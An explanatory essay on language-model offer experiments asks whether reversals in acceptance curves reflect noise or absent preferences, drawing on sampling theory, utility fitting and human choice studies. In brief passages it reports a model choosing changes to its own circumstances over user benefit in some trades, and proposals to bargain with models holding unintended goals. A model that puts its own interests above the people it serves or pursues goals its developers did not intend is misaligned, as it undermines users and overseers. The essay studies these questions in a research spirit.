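# Reversals and inconsistent answers in language-model offer experiments: unstable preference or noisy measurement?

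## How offer-sequence experiments on language models work

An offer-sequence experiment measures how large an offer has to be before a language model accepts it. A researcher writes a prompt containing an offer, such as a sum of money for a tedious task, and records whether the model accepts or refuses. The researcher then repeats the prompt with only the sum changed. The full set of offers, ordered by size, is the offer sequence. It may use stated penalties, such as a level of pain, instead of payments. If a model refuses small sums and accepts large ones, the point where its answers change is an estimate of how the payment weighs against the task. "Preference" in this work means a regular pattern in choices and implies nothing about experience.

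Developers have begun to use choices of this kind as evidence about what, if anything, is good or bad for a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a welfare assessment, and its interviews show why researchers want evidence besides self-report. In 93.9% of replies, the model hedged that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic also had the model choose between changes to its own circumstances, such as the ability to end conversations, and benefits to users that ranged from trivial to very large. The model chose the change to its circumstances in 25% of the trades against helpfulness, and almost never when doing so would cause someone more than a brief annoyance. The system card for its successor, Mythos 5.2, also includes a welfare assessment, in which Zvi Mowshowitz found "few surprises" (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

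The other practical use is in bargaining. Some safety researchers propose offering money or computing time to a model that has goals its developers did not intend, in exchange for honest work or evidence of its own misbehaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes these proposals and defines what an AI system "wants" as whatever would meaningfully change its behaviour if the system got it. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that inner experience doesn't matter as long as the system responds to the incentive. But if a model accepts $100 in one call and refuses it in the next, the developer doesn't know how much to offer, and it is unclear who the other party to the deal is.

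### From a prompt to an acceptance curve

Each answer normally comes from a fresh call, which is a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier answers. Otherwise, the model may accept $1,000 just because it accepted $100 earlier in the conversation. Replicates are fresh calls with the same prompt, and replicate disagreement occurs when they return different answers. The acceptance rate for an offer is the fraction of its replicates in which the model accepts. The observed rates are estimates of the acceptance curve, which plots the probability of acceptance against the size of the offer.

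The threshold, or switch point, is the offer at which that probability crosses one half. A curve is monotonic if it never falls as the offer improves. A reversal occurs when the model accepts a better offer at a lower rate than a worse one. If the sequence consists of costs, the smaller cost is the better offer. A reversal in the observed counts may or may not reflect a real dip in the model's underlying probability of accepting.

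Asking about each offer separately can show whether a model has an acceptance threshold, which an average acceptance rate can't. A model that accepts only the offers in the upper half of the range has the same overall acceptance rate as one that accepts half the time at every size, but only the first has a threshold. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) put a fixed schedule of offers to twelve models in a bargaining game and found that three had no threshold.

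Models' responses often don't move steadily in one direction as the stakes rise. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) had ten models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split. As the sum grew, one model's proposals declined steadily, while those of the other nine moved non-monotonically or stayed stable. This result is suggestive, but it can't be used as a count of reversals, because the models were making offers rather than accepting them and a stable proposal is not a reversal.

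A model has a stable preference over an offer sequence if the same monotonic acceptance curve recurs across fresh calls and across wordings with the same meaning. Its answers to a given offer can still vary, because a curve that climbs gradually from zero to one passes through a region where some replicates accept and others refuse. But harmless changes to the prompt, such as swapping the labels on two options, must not move the curve. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) tested that swap on three models. The estimated weights on each feature stayed similar, but all three models showed some bias from the order of the options.

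### Sampling and temperature

Replicates can differ because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer by a random draw. The language model computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software turns these scores into the probabilities used in the draw. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the high scores. Suppose the model must reply with a single token, "accept" or "refuse", with scores *a* and *r*. At temperature *T*, and ignoring all other tokens,

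P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *r*)/*T*)).

If a model's scores give an 80% chance of acceptance at *T* = 1, the odds of acceptance are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Doubling it takes their square root, 2 to 1, or about 67%. In the limit of zero temperature, called greedy decoding, the model always picks the higher-scoring answer, so replicates agree almost perfectly whatever the underlying odds. Agreement between replicates at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference.

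In this formula, the probability is one half whenever *a* equals *r*, at every temperature above zero. For one-token answers, temperature therefore changes the steepness of the acceptance curve but not its threshold. This no longer holds if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because chance then enters at each token of the reasoning. Two replicates can reach opposite conclusions, with the final answer in each nearly certain given the reasoning before it.

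### The pain and pleasure experiments of 2024

The method comes from animal research, in which scientists test, for instance, whether an animal will tolerate a more extreme temperature to get tastier food. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, adapted it for language models as a text game. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the stated goal of maximising points. In one version, choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity, given either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the other version, choosing 2 brought pleasure. The researchers tested nine models at temperature 1, with 50 calls at each intensity. With no pain or pleasure on offer, all nine models chose 3 every time, which showed that they could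 play the basic game.

To find the threshold, Keeling and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

P(choose 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁*x*))),

where *x* is the intensity, and solved for the point where the probability is one half, which is *x* = −β₀/β₁. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ each went from mostly choosing 3 to mostly avoiding it. The steepness varied enormously between models. One extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.90 for the small LLaMA 3.1-8b.

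These models are long out of date, but the experiment raised a puzzle that later work has had to deal with. On the verbal scale, Command R+ moved away from option 3 as the pain grew, then went back to it when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three quarters of calls at "extremely intense" pain and in fewer than one in ten at "excruciating". A logistic curve can only rise throughout or fall throughout, so it cannot show either pattern. The Opus result does not appear in the raw acceptance rates either, because the analysis counted refusals together with choices of 1 or 2, and Opus never chose 3 at any level.

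Keeling and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models ranked the labels differently than intended, treating "extremely intense" as worse than "excruciating". That is plausible for adjectives but much less so for sums of money, whose order is clear.

### Choices in the design

Later experiments have changed nearly every part of this set-up. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the points game and the 50 separate calls per level but replaced pain with threats such as shutdown and deletion. Others have changed the form of the answer. A forced choice of one digit or letter is easy to count, while free text lets the model explain, hedge or refuse. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) combines the two by asking for reasoning first and then for one option from a fixed list.

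*PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, normally takes a single-letter answer under greedy decoding. When it added free-text reasoning or changed the layout of the options, the trade-off between price and quality changed in strength but did not reverse in any case where the data allowed an estimate. This is somewhat reassuring for experimenters who only need the direction of a preference, but not for those who need a threshold in dollars, because the dollar estimates moved with the format.

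The payoff can be a reward or a penalty, and it can fall on the model or on somebody else. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asks whether the model would recommend a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if a scientific prediction is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong. Someone maximising expected points should accept when the chance of being right exceeds 5%, 10%, 20% and 33% respectively. The threshold in this experiment therefore reflects the model's belief about the prediction as much as its liking for points, and the same ambiguity can arise whenever an offer involves risk.

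Most offers are also hypothetical, and a model may treat them that way. Researchers have occasionally honoured one. According to Transformer, for example, Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish donated $4,000 on behalf of Claude 3 Opus.

### One list or many calls

The design choice that affects reversals most is whether to ask about each offer in a separate call or present the whole sequence at once. Economists who study people often use a list with one pair of options per row, and some design the list so that answers must be consistent. In *I Choose For You* (2026), clicking the left option in any row filled in the left option for every row above it and the right option for every row below. The experimenters wanted a single switching point because their theory assumes one.

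Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave language models a list with a similar restriction. Each of its eight rows offered a choice between a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 cents down the list, and 20 cents in four weeks. The prompt asked only for the number of the row where the model would first switch to the later payment. Eight separate yes-or-no choices can produce 256 patterns, but a single row number can represent only eight of them, all with exactly one threshold. In this format, a model cannot report a reversal or indicate that it would never switch.

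The inconsistency then appears between repeated answers to the same question. Llama3-8b and GPT-4o gave scattered row numbers, and Mazyaki and colleagues compare them to random number generators. In a follow-up conversation, DeepSeek's model gave row 7 once and row 5 another time. Either answer alone looks like a tidy preference, but they imply different choices at both 16 and 15 cents. When asked why its choice had changed, the model's reply was that both rows fell within the normal human range and that switching at row 5 suggested a lower tolerance for waiting. The second claim is backwards, because a person who gives up 16 cents now in order to wait is more patient than one who waits only once the immediate offer falls to 14. Alibaba's Qwen model gave row 5 and then row 4, also with a fluent justification for the change. Such explanations are poor evidence about what produced the answers.

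Asking directly for a price has the same limitation as asking for a row. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks for the maximum that a described user would pay for an item, and each call returns one number. Repeated calls can show how much that number varies, but only separate calls for each offer can show a model refusing $10,000 after accepting $1,000.

### An invented example

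In this invented example, a researcher offers a model six sums of money for a tedious task, making each offer five times, and gets these counts.

| Offer | Acceptances out of 5 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0% |
| $10 | 1 | 20% |
| $100 | 4 | 80% |
| $1,000 | 5 | 100% |
| $10,000 | 3 | 60% |
| $100,000 | 5 | 100% |

The acceptance rate crosses one half between $10 and $100. A straight line between those two points, with the offers on a logarithmic scale, puts the threshold at about $32. Answers varied across replicates at $10, $100 and $10,000. The model accepted $1,000 every time but accepted $10,000 only three times out of five, which is a reversal. Greedy decoding could have hidden this reversal, because if the true probability of a one-token "accept" were 60% at $10,000, it would have returned "accept" on every call.

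Four explanations could account for counts like these:

- The model has one stable preference whose true curve never falls, and the dip is noise in a handful of calls.
- The model has no stable preference, so that another prompt with the same meaning would produce a different curve.
- The model has several preferences and each call samples one of them, some accepting $10,000 and some refusing it.
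- The model has a consistent preference that does not rise with the offer, perhaps because $10,000 for a tedious task resembles a scam, although the five acceptances at $100,000 would then need a reason of their own.

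## The view that a stable preference is measured with noise

On the noise view, a model assigns a fixed value to each offer and a fixed negative value to the task, and a random error affects the comparison each time it answers. Replicates disagree because the errors differ. Economists and psychologists routinely assume this about people, for whom the random error is a hypothesis about the mind. The assumption suits language models unusually well because their software draws each token at random, so replicates would sometimes disagree even if the scores behind the draw formed a consistent ranking.

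### Deriving the acceptance curve

Write *v*(*x*) for the value of an offer of size *x*, and *c* for the cost of the task on the same scale. In each call a fresh error *sε* enters the comparison, where *ε* is a random number distributed symmetrically around zero and *s* sets the size of the noise. The model accepts if *v*(*x*) − *c* + *sε* is above zero. Let *F*(*z*) be the probability that *ε* is less than *z*. Because *ε* is symmetric, *F*(*z*) is also the probability that *ε* is greater than −*z*, which gives the acceptance curve

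p(*x*) = *F*((*v*(*x*) − *c*)/*s*).

*F* increases from zero to one, so p(*x*) rises smoothly as long as *v*(*x*) does. At the threshold the value equals the cost, and p = *F*(0) = 1/2. Two replicates of the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at the threshold, 32% where the model accepts 80% of the time and 2% where it accepts 99% of the time. The noise view therefore predicts that disagreement should be most common near the threshold. If replicates disagreed as often at $1 and at $100,000 as they did near the threshold, noise of this kind could not be the main reason.

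The psychologist L. L. Thurstone, writing in 1927, gave the errors a normal distribution, which makes *F* the cumulative normal curve Φ. If accepting and refusing have independent errors, *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances. The logistic form instead gives each option an error from the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors is symmetric, and the result is

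p(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v*(*x*) − *c*)/*s*)).

With suitable scaling, the two curves differ noticeably only in the tails. The logistic curve has the same form as the formula for the probability of sampling a one-token answer, with the gap between the scores for "accept" and "refuse" replacing *v*(*x*) − *c* and the temperature replacing *s*. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the match is exact. Drawing a token in the usual way is equivalent to adding an independent Gumbel error, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's score and picking the highest total.

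The bare curve can explain only some of the inconsistent answers in the previous section's invented example. The acceptance rates of 20% at $10 and 80% at $100 correspond to odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. If value rises with the logarithm of the sum, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 16, giving 64 to 1 at $1,000 and 1,024 to 1 at $10,000. Two or more refusals in five calls at $10,000 would then occur in about one of every 100,000 sets of five calls.

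A lapse rate makes the model less brittle. Some answers have nothing to do with the size of the offer, for example when a safety habit triggers a refusal or the model replies in the wrong format. If the model accepts regardless in a fraction *g* of calls and refuses regardless in a fraction *l*, the curve becomes

p(*x*) = *g* + (1 − *g* − *l*) *F*((*v*(*x*) − *c*)/*s*).

If *g* and *l* are both 5%, the chance of two or more refusals at $10,000 rises to about 2%, which is low but no longer negligible.

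Lapses can be frequent, and they can move the measured threshold. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option labels. Counting such replies as refusals lowers the ceiling of the curve to about 75%. If a model lapses into refusing 20% of the time, regardless of the offer, and never lapses into accepting, its overall acceptance rate reaches one half only where *F* is 0.625, so the measured threshold is higher than the offer at which value equals cost.

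### When the true curve can fall

If the noise has the same size at every offer, the true curve cannot fall as offers improve, with or without constant lapse rates. A better offer has at least as high a value, dividing values by a constant noise size preserves their order, and *F* never decreases. Any reversal in the observed counts must then be sampling noise, and it should disappear as the researcher adds calls.

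But the noise may grow with the stakes. If *s* becomes a function *s*(*x*), then above the threshold the curve falls wherever the noise grows proportionally faster than the surplus *v*(*x*) − *c*, that is, wherever

*s*′/*s* > *v*′/(*v* − *c*).

With the logistic form, an acceptance rate of 0.95 means that the surplus is 2.94 times the noise, and a rate of 0.70 means that it is 0.85 times the noise. Acceptance would fall from 0.95 to 0.70 if, for instance, a larger offer doubled the surplus but increased the noise sevenfold. This reversal is real, and extra calls will not remove it, even though the model's underlying preference is for the larger offer.

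As long as the value exceeds the cost, more noise can push acceptance down towards one half but never below it, because the quantity inside *F* is positive and a symmetric *F* is above one half for every positive number. So if a model accepted $1,000 in 95% of calls and $10,000 in only 30%, and the gap persisted over hundreds of calls, no choice of *s*(*x*) could reconcile those rates with symmetric noise and a value that rises with the offer.

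A defender of the noise view could drop the assumption that errors are symmetric. Acceptance can then fall below one half if large offers bring more automatic refusals, or errors that mostly push towards refusing. But little of the view seems to remain, because "preference" here means only a regular pattern in a model's choices, and an error that reliably pushes a model towards refusing large offers is such a pattern.

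The 60% acceptance rate at $10,000 in the invented example is above one half, so this view allows it. Growing noise is still an awkward explanation, because the noise would have to shrink again by $100,000, where the model accepted every time.

### Repeated choices in people

The same problem appeared earlier in experiments on people. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people the same gambles many times and found that acceptance rose gradually with the size of the prize. They treated the prize that a person accepted half the time as the point of indifference, and experimenters now define a model's threshold the same way.

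Mosteller and Nogee used inconsistent answers to measure utility, treating a person as indifferent to a gamble they accepted half the time. Suppose a gamble pays a prize *a* with probability *P* and otherwise costs a fixed stake. If losing the stake has a utility of −1 and declining the gamble has a utility of 0, the expected gain equals the expected loss at indifference, so *P* · *u*(*a*) = 1 − *P*, and *u*(*a*) = (1 − *P*)/*P*. For someone who accepts half the time when the chance of winning is one in three, the prize has a utility of 2. Mosteller and Nogee repeated the procedure with seven values of *P* to get seven points on each person's utility curve.

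The method depends heavily on each person's choice probabilities staying constant through all the repetitions, but people learn and get bored. Fresh calls to a fixed model meet this condition almost by construction, provided that the company serving the model doesn't change it partway through. In this respect, the noise model is more likely to work for language models than for people.

Amos Tversky (1969) also assumed that repeated choices vary. In a passage that Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote, he attributes inconsistent repeated choices to "inherent variability or momentary fluctuation in the evaluative process" and suggests defining preference in terms of probabilities. His own experiments looked for intransitive preferences, which rank A above B, B above C and C above A. To find a pattern that noise should not produce, he tested a rule called weak stochastic transitivity: if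 a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they should choose A over C at least half the time. Any model with one fixed value per option and symmetric noise satisfies this rule, because the more valuable option in a pair is always chosen more than half the time. Tversky reported violations in two settings, one of which used simple monetary lotteries.

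The evidence for intransitive preferences has weakened since Tversky's study. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They point out that someone whose ranking changes between occasions can break the rule even if every ranking they hold is transitive. Much of the data was consistent with transitive preferences. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor note that early replications of the lottery task supported Tversky's result, but more recent ones cast doubt on it.

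This only partly supports the noise view. Regenwetter and colleagues fitted models that mix several rankings, so the models' success shows that people's choices are compatible with transitivity, but it doesn't show whether each person has one ranking or many.

The closest human counterpart to a reversal comes from price lists. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people a list of ten choices between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, so a consistent person should switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one once. In the first low-stakes round, 28 of the 212 participants (13%) went back to the safer lottery after choosing the riskier one, compared with 14 (7%) in the final low-stakes round.

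Economists disagree about what such multiple switching means. If it comes from random error, or from a person who is indifferent across several rows and picks arbitrarily, the extra switches should cluster around the person's threshold, where the two lotteries are nearly equal in value. Offering an "either" option would help to tell these two cases apart. Someone who has misunderstood the task may switch anywhere, including in the last row, where the safer lottery pays a certain $2.00 and the riskier one a certain $3.85. The rate of multiple switching halved between rounds, which suggests error or misunderstanding, since there is no obvious reason why practice would reduce indifference. Indifference is also a suspect explanation because it could be applied to any inconsistency.

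A person filling in a list can see every row and make the answers consistent, which a model answering each row in a fresh call can't do. With the same amount of noise, the model should therefore produce more reversals near its threshold than people do.

### Why harder comparisons are noisier

Without an independent reason to expect it, noise that grows with the stakes would be an ad hoc repair. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a reason, at least for people. In their theory the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

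P(*x* over *y*) = *G*((*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ)/*d*(*x*, *y*)),

where *G* is an increasing function with *G*(0) = 1/2 and *d* measures how dissimilar the options are. For options with several features, *d* is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature. If *x* is at least as good on every feature and better on some, *d* equals the total difference in value, the ratio is 1 and the comparison is as easy as it can be. If *x* is better in some ways and worse in others, the advantages and disadvantages cancel in the numerator but add up in the denominator, so the ratio shrinks. Shubatt and Yang's preferred version of *G* also has a "tremble" term, an error rate that remains even in the easiest comparisons and does the job of a lapse rate.

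Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between phone plans. Participants chose for a customer with known data usage, so each problem had a correct answer. Each participant made 50 choices, and 10 of the problems came up again. People changed their answers about 5% of the time when one plan came close to being better in every way, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were hardest. In a large existing dataset of lottery choices, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. If the two answers to a repeated problem are independent draws with the same probabilities, 5% disagreement means a person picks their favoured option about 97% of the time, and 30% means about 82%. Controlling for the difference in value didn't remove the pattern, so closeness to the threshold isn't the whole explanation.

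When the theory is applied to offers of money for a tedious task, the ratio is (*m* − *c*)/(*m* + *c*), where *m* is the value of the payment and *c* is the disutility of the task. The denominator, which represents the noise, grows with the payment, but the ratio still rises towards 1. Raising the payment alone therefore never makes acceptance less likely, so it does not produce a reversal.

A reversal requires the larger offer to bring in new considerations. Suppose the task costs 20 and the payment is worth 100, for a ratio of 0.67 (80/120). If the payment doubles, its size might raise two further considerations, one worth 150 in favour of accepting (such as the good the money could do) and one worth 150 against (such as the suspicion of a trick). The net value then rises from 80 to 180, but the ratio drops to 0.35 (180/520). With no trembles and a curvature setting of 2 in Shubatt and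 Yang's formula for *G*, acceptance falls from 94% to 79%. This seems to me the most plausible version of growing noise. Researchers could test it by removing the distracting considerations from the prompt, which should make the dip go away.

Shubatt and Yang describe the effect of complexity on choices between two options as "noisy, but unbiased", which matches the rule that noise cannot move the acceptance rate past one half. But when an option is hard to compare with a list of prices, their theory predicts that people will value it too close to the middle of the list. A researcher who shows a model the whole offer sequence at once could therefore get a threshold that is repeatable but wrong, because it depends on the range of offers shown. Shubatt and Yang's theory also implies a single switch point in every list, so it does not explain the multiple switching that Holt and Laury saw.

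### Utility functions fitted to language models

The best-known evidence that language models have stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or an asteroid striking Earth, and asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. Testing all of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs would have been expensive, so an algorithm chose pairs, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value or had appeared in few comparisons.

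Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstone model. Each outcome *o* has a utility drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean *μ*(*o*) and variance *σ*²(*o*), which gives

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))).

This model gives each outcome its own variance, so noise can grow with the stakes. It could therefore fit a drop in acceptance from 95% to 70% as the offer gets larger, but if acceptance dropped to 30%, the fitted mean of the larger offer would have to be lower than that of refusing.

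The results favour coherence, especially in larger models. As models scaled up, the fitted utilities predicted a larger share of held-out choices, and the choices became more decisive. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In larger models, linear functions of the network's internal activations could also predict the utilities nearly as well as the direct fit did. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options. For both models, the mean utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

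This is strong evidence that the answers are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence about thresholds. When outcomes range from a kayak to a global catastrophe, two sets of utilities can correlate highly despite large shifts among outcomes of similar value, and a threshold is by definition a point where two values are similar. The accuracy score also reduces each pair to its majority answer, so it cannot show whether replicates disagree as often as the fitted variances imply. And since the algorithm leaves many pairs untested, the fit could in principle rank $10 above $10,000 even if the model never chose between them. Such a misordering should count as a reversal only if a direct comparison confirms it.

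When two outcomes were close in value, GPT-4o often picked "A" whichever outcome it stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, and they show that averaging over the two orders of the options makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking. But a model that always answers "A" gives the same answer every time it sees either prompt. Pooling the two orders produces a 50–50 split, which the Thurstone model treats as random error even though the order determined which outcome was chosen.

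Some of the analyses also exclude the cases that matter most for reversals. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to each good's utilities and dropped goods that fitted badly. A logarithmic curve moves in only one direction, so this step would tend to exclude a good whose utility rose and then fell. Similarly, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, which reports hotel-booking experiments, omits from its main results four smaller language models for which its logit model failed. Some of their choices implied a preference for higher prices or followed the order of the options. The logit model treats variability in responses as sampling noise, but the experiments ran at temperature 0, where very little sampling noise remains, so most of the misfit must have come from another source.

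### Reading log-odds instead of counting answers

With an open-weight model, a researcher can eliminate sampling noise by reading the probability of an answer directly instead of estimating it from replicates. One run of the network over the prompt gives the token scores, and the difference between the scores for two answers is the log-odds between them at temperature 1. If the log-odds of accepting a one-token offer are lower at $10,000 than at $1,000, the dip is real for that pair of prompts.

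Growing noise cannot come from the random draw, because the experimenter sets the temperature and the draw is equally noisy at every offer. If acceptance falls, the gap between the scores must have shrunk. The model may still value the larger offer more and express this less sharply, but the scores alone don't show whether the surplus is smaller or *s* is larger.

Buchanan and Foster used this method on seven open-weight models. For five proprietary ones they relied on repeated samples or, where the provider supplied them, token probabilities. Each prompt offered two financial portfolios, described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and the model chose one with a single letter. To remove the effect of position, they swapped the portfolios and took half the difference between the two log-odds gaps:

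Δ*z* = ½(Δ*u* − Δ*u*ₛ),

where Δ*u* is the log-odds of "A" over "B" in the original order and Δ*u*ₛ is the same quantity after the swap. A constant bias towards "A" appears in both terms and cancels.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity, meaning that they favoured the portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk in every test that included one. Transitivity was also high, at 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and above 0.95 for the rest. Both results fit the noise view very well.

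The monotonicity result doesn't carry over easily to offer sequences. The score only records which portfolio the model is more likely to choose, so 51% would count as much as 99.9%. In practice the margins were wide, but the comparisons were easy, since both portfolios were in the same prompt and the numbers showed which was better. In an offer sequence, the model weighs each sum against the task and never compares $1,000 with $10,000 directly. A model could therefore choose $10,000 over $1,000 every time and still accept $1,000 for the task but refuse $10,000.

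In Buchanan and Foster's own data, position had more influence when the comparison was harder. Across the seven open-weight models, position alone determined the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons with a clearly better portfolio, in 14% of those that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those between portfolios of equal estimated utility. The average strength of preference fell across the same three groups, from a log-odds gap of 6.1 (about 450 to 1) to 4.2 (67 to 1) and then 1.8 (6 to 1). Shubatt and Yang found a similar pattern in people, except that the irrelevant influence here is a systematic bias rather than random error.

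Their continuity test is more like an offer sequence. It improves one portfolio in small steps while the alternative stays fixed, and nearly every model with a reported score passes perfectly. But passing only requires the model's log-odds to be negative at some step and positive at another, so a curve that rose, dipped below zero and rose again would also pass. The score therefore cannot establish that the movement along these paths is smooth and monotone, as Buchanan and Foster describe it, though it may well be.

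Other results count against the assumption that each option has one fixed value. Under that assumption, adding a third portfolio clearly worse than the other two should not change the odds between them. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920, and a score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. A simple utility formula that rewards return and penalises risk explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds on portfolio pairs selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on randomly chosen pairs. Some of the unexplained variation may come from the formula having the wrong shape, but none comes from sampling, because the log-odds contain no sampling noise.

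The method also works only when the model answers immediately. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller models reason before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Because chance also enters during the reasoning, the log-odds of the final letter no longer give the overall acceptance rate, and the researcher has to go back to counting replicates.

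## The view that there is no stable preference to measure

On this view, a model places no stable value on $10,000, so its answers can't be noisy measurements of one. The prompt produces the answer, and a different prompt would have produced a different answer that was neither more nor less accurate. A researcher can still fit a logistic curve to the answers and solve for a threshold, since the calculation needs only a set of acceptance rates, but the threshold would describe only that set of prompts.

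If the model has no stable preference, reversals are unsurprising. Replacing $1,000 with $10,000 changes the prompt, perhaps making it more like the scam emails in the model's training data, and the model has no fixed ranking of offers that would keep its two answers consistent. Repeating the same prompts would not remove such a reversal, but rewording them might remove it or move it to a different offer.

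Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, argue that reported preferences are "context-conditioned measurements" rather than fixed properties of a model. They had five models make pairwise choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. For each combination of model, question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the two contexts produced different choices, and found that they did in 37% of the 300 combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama-3.1-8B the least.

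Their other experiment is closer to an offer sequence because it estimated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another. Changing the context shifted these rates by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would move a $100 threshold to about $250 or $40.

This is good evidence that a threshold measured in one setting may not hold in another, but weaker evidence that no stable preference exists within a setting. Rewording the prompt and changing the temperature had much smaller effects than changing the task, and the order of outcomes across categories stayed broadly the same. The shifts were also systematic, with all five models moving towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when they had no task. People, too, may charge different amounts for the same chore in different circumstances.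 The stronger claim, that answers are inconsistent even within one sequence of offers, needs different evidence.

### Constructed preferences in people

Psychologists made a similar claim about people decades earlier. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people facing important or unfamiliar choices construct their preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a "master list." He illustrates this with Tversky and Thaler's story of three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The noise view treats a language model like the first umpire, assuming it has a preference that its answers may misreport. Slovic's account treats people making these choices like the third, because the preference doesn't exist until they are asked for it.

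The best-known evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. These differ from the reversals found in offer sequences. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. One had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Each bet had an expected gain of 9 chips. People chose the two about equally often, but about 88% of the time they set a higher selling price on the bet with the bigger prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the other one.

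Symmetric random error doesn't explain such a lopsided pattern. According to the explanation Slovic reports, people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the probabilities. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts, designed experiments to address them, and still found the effect. Later experimenters eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A later collection edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also called *The Construction of Preference*, describes people building preferences from "whatever cues are available".

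In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) report the closest human parallel to fitting a curve where no lasting valuation exists. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Although this irrelevant number moved the prices, the order of the products was stable, and more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

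In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played people an unpleasant sound and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again for various lengths of time. People who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Ariely and colleagues argue that the first answer is largely arbitrary and that people then keep later answers consistent with it, which creates an "illusion of order". Such effects may be smaller than the early experiments suggested. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found a moderate effect of irrelevant numbers on valuations.

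This mechanism can't work the same way in a language model that answers each offer in a fresh call, because the model has no earlier answer to be consistent with. But the prompts in a sequence usually share the same instructions, which could have the same effect as the social security number. If the instructions mention an example payment of $50, the model sees that figure in every call, and it could shift the whole acceptance curve without making it less smooth. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the threshold would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

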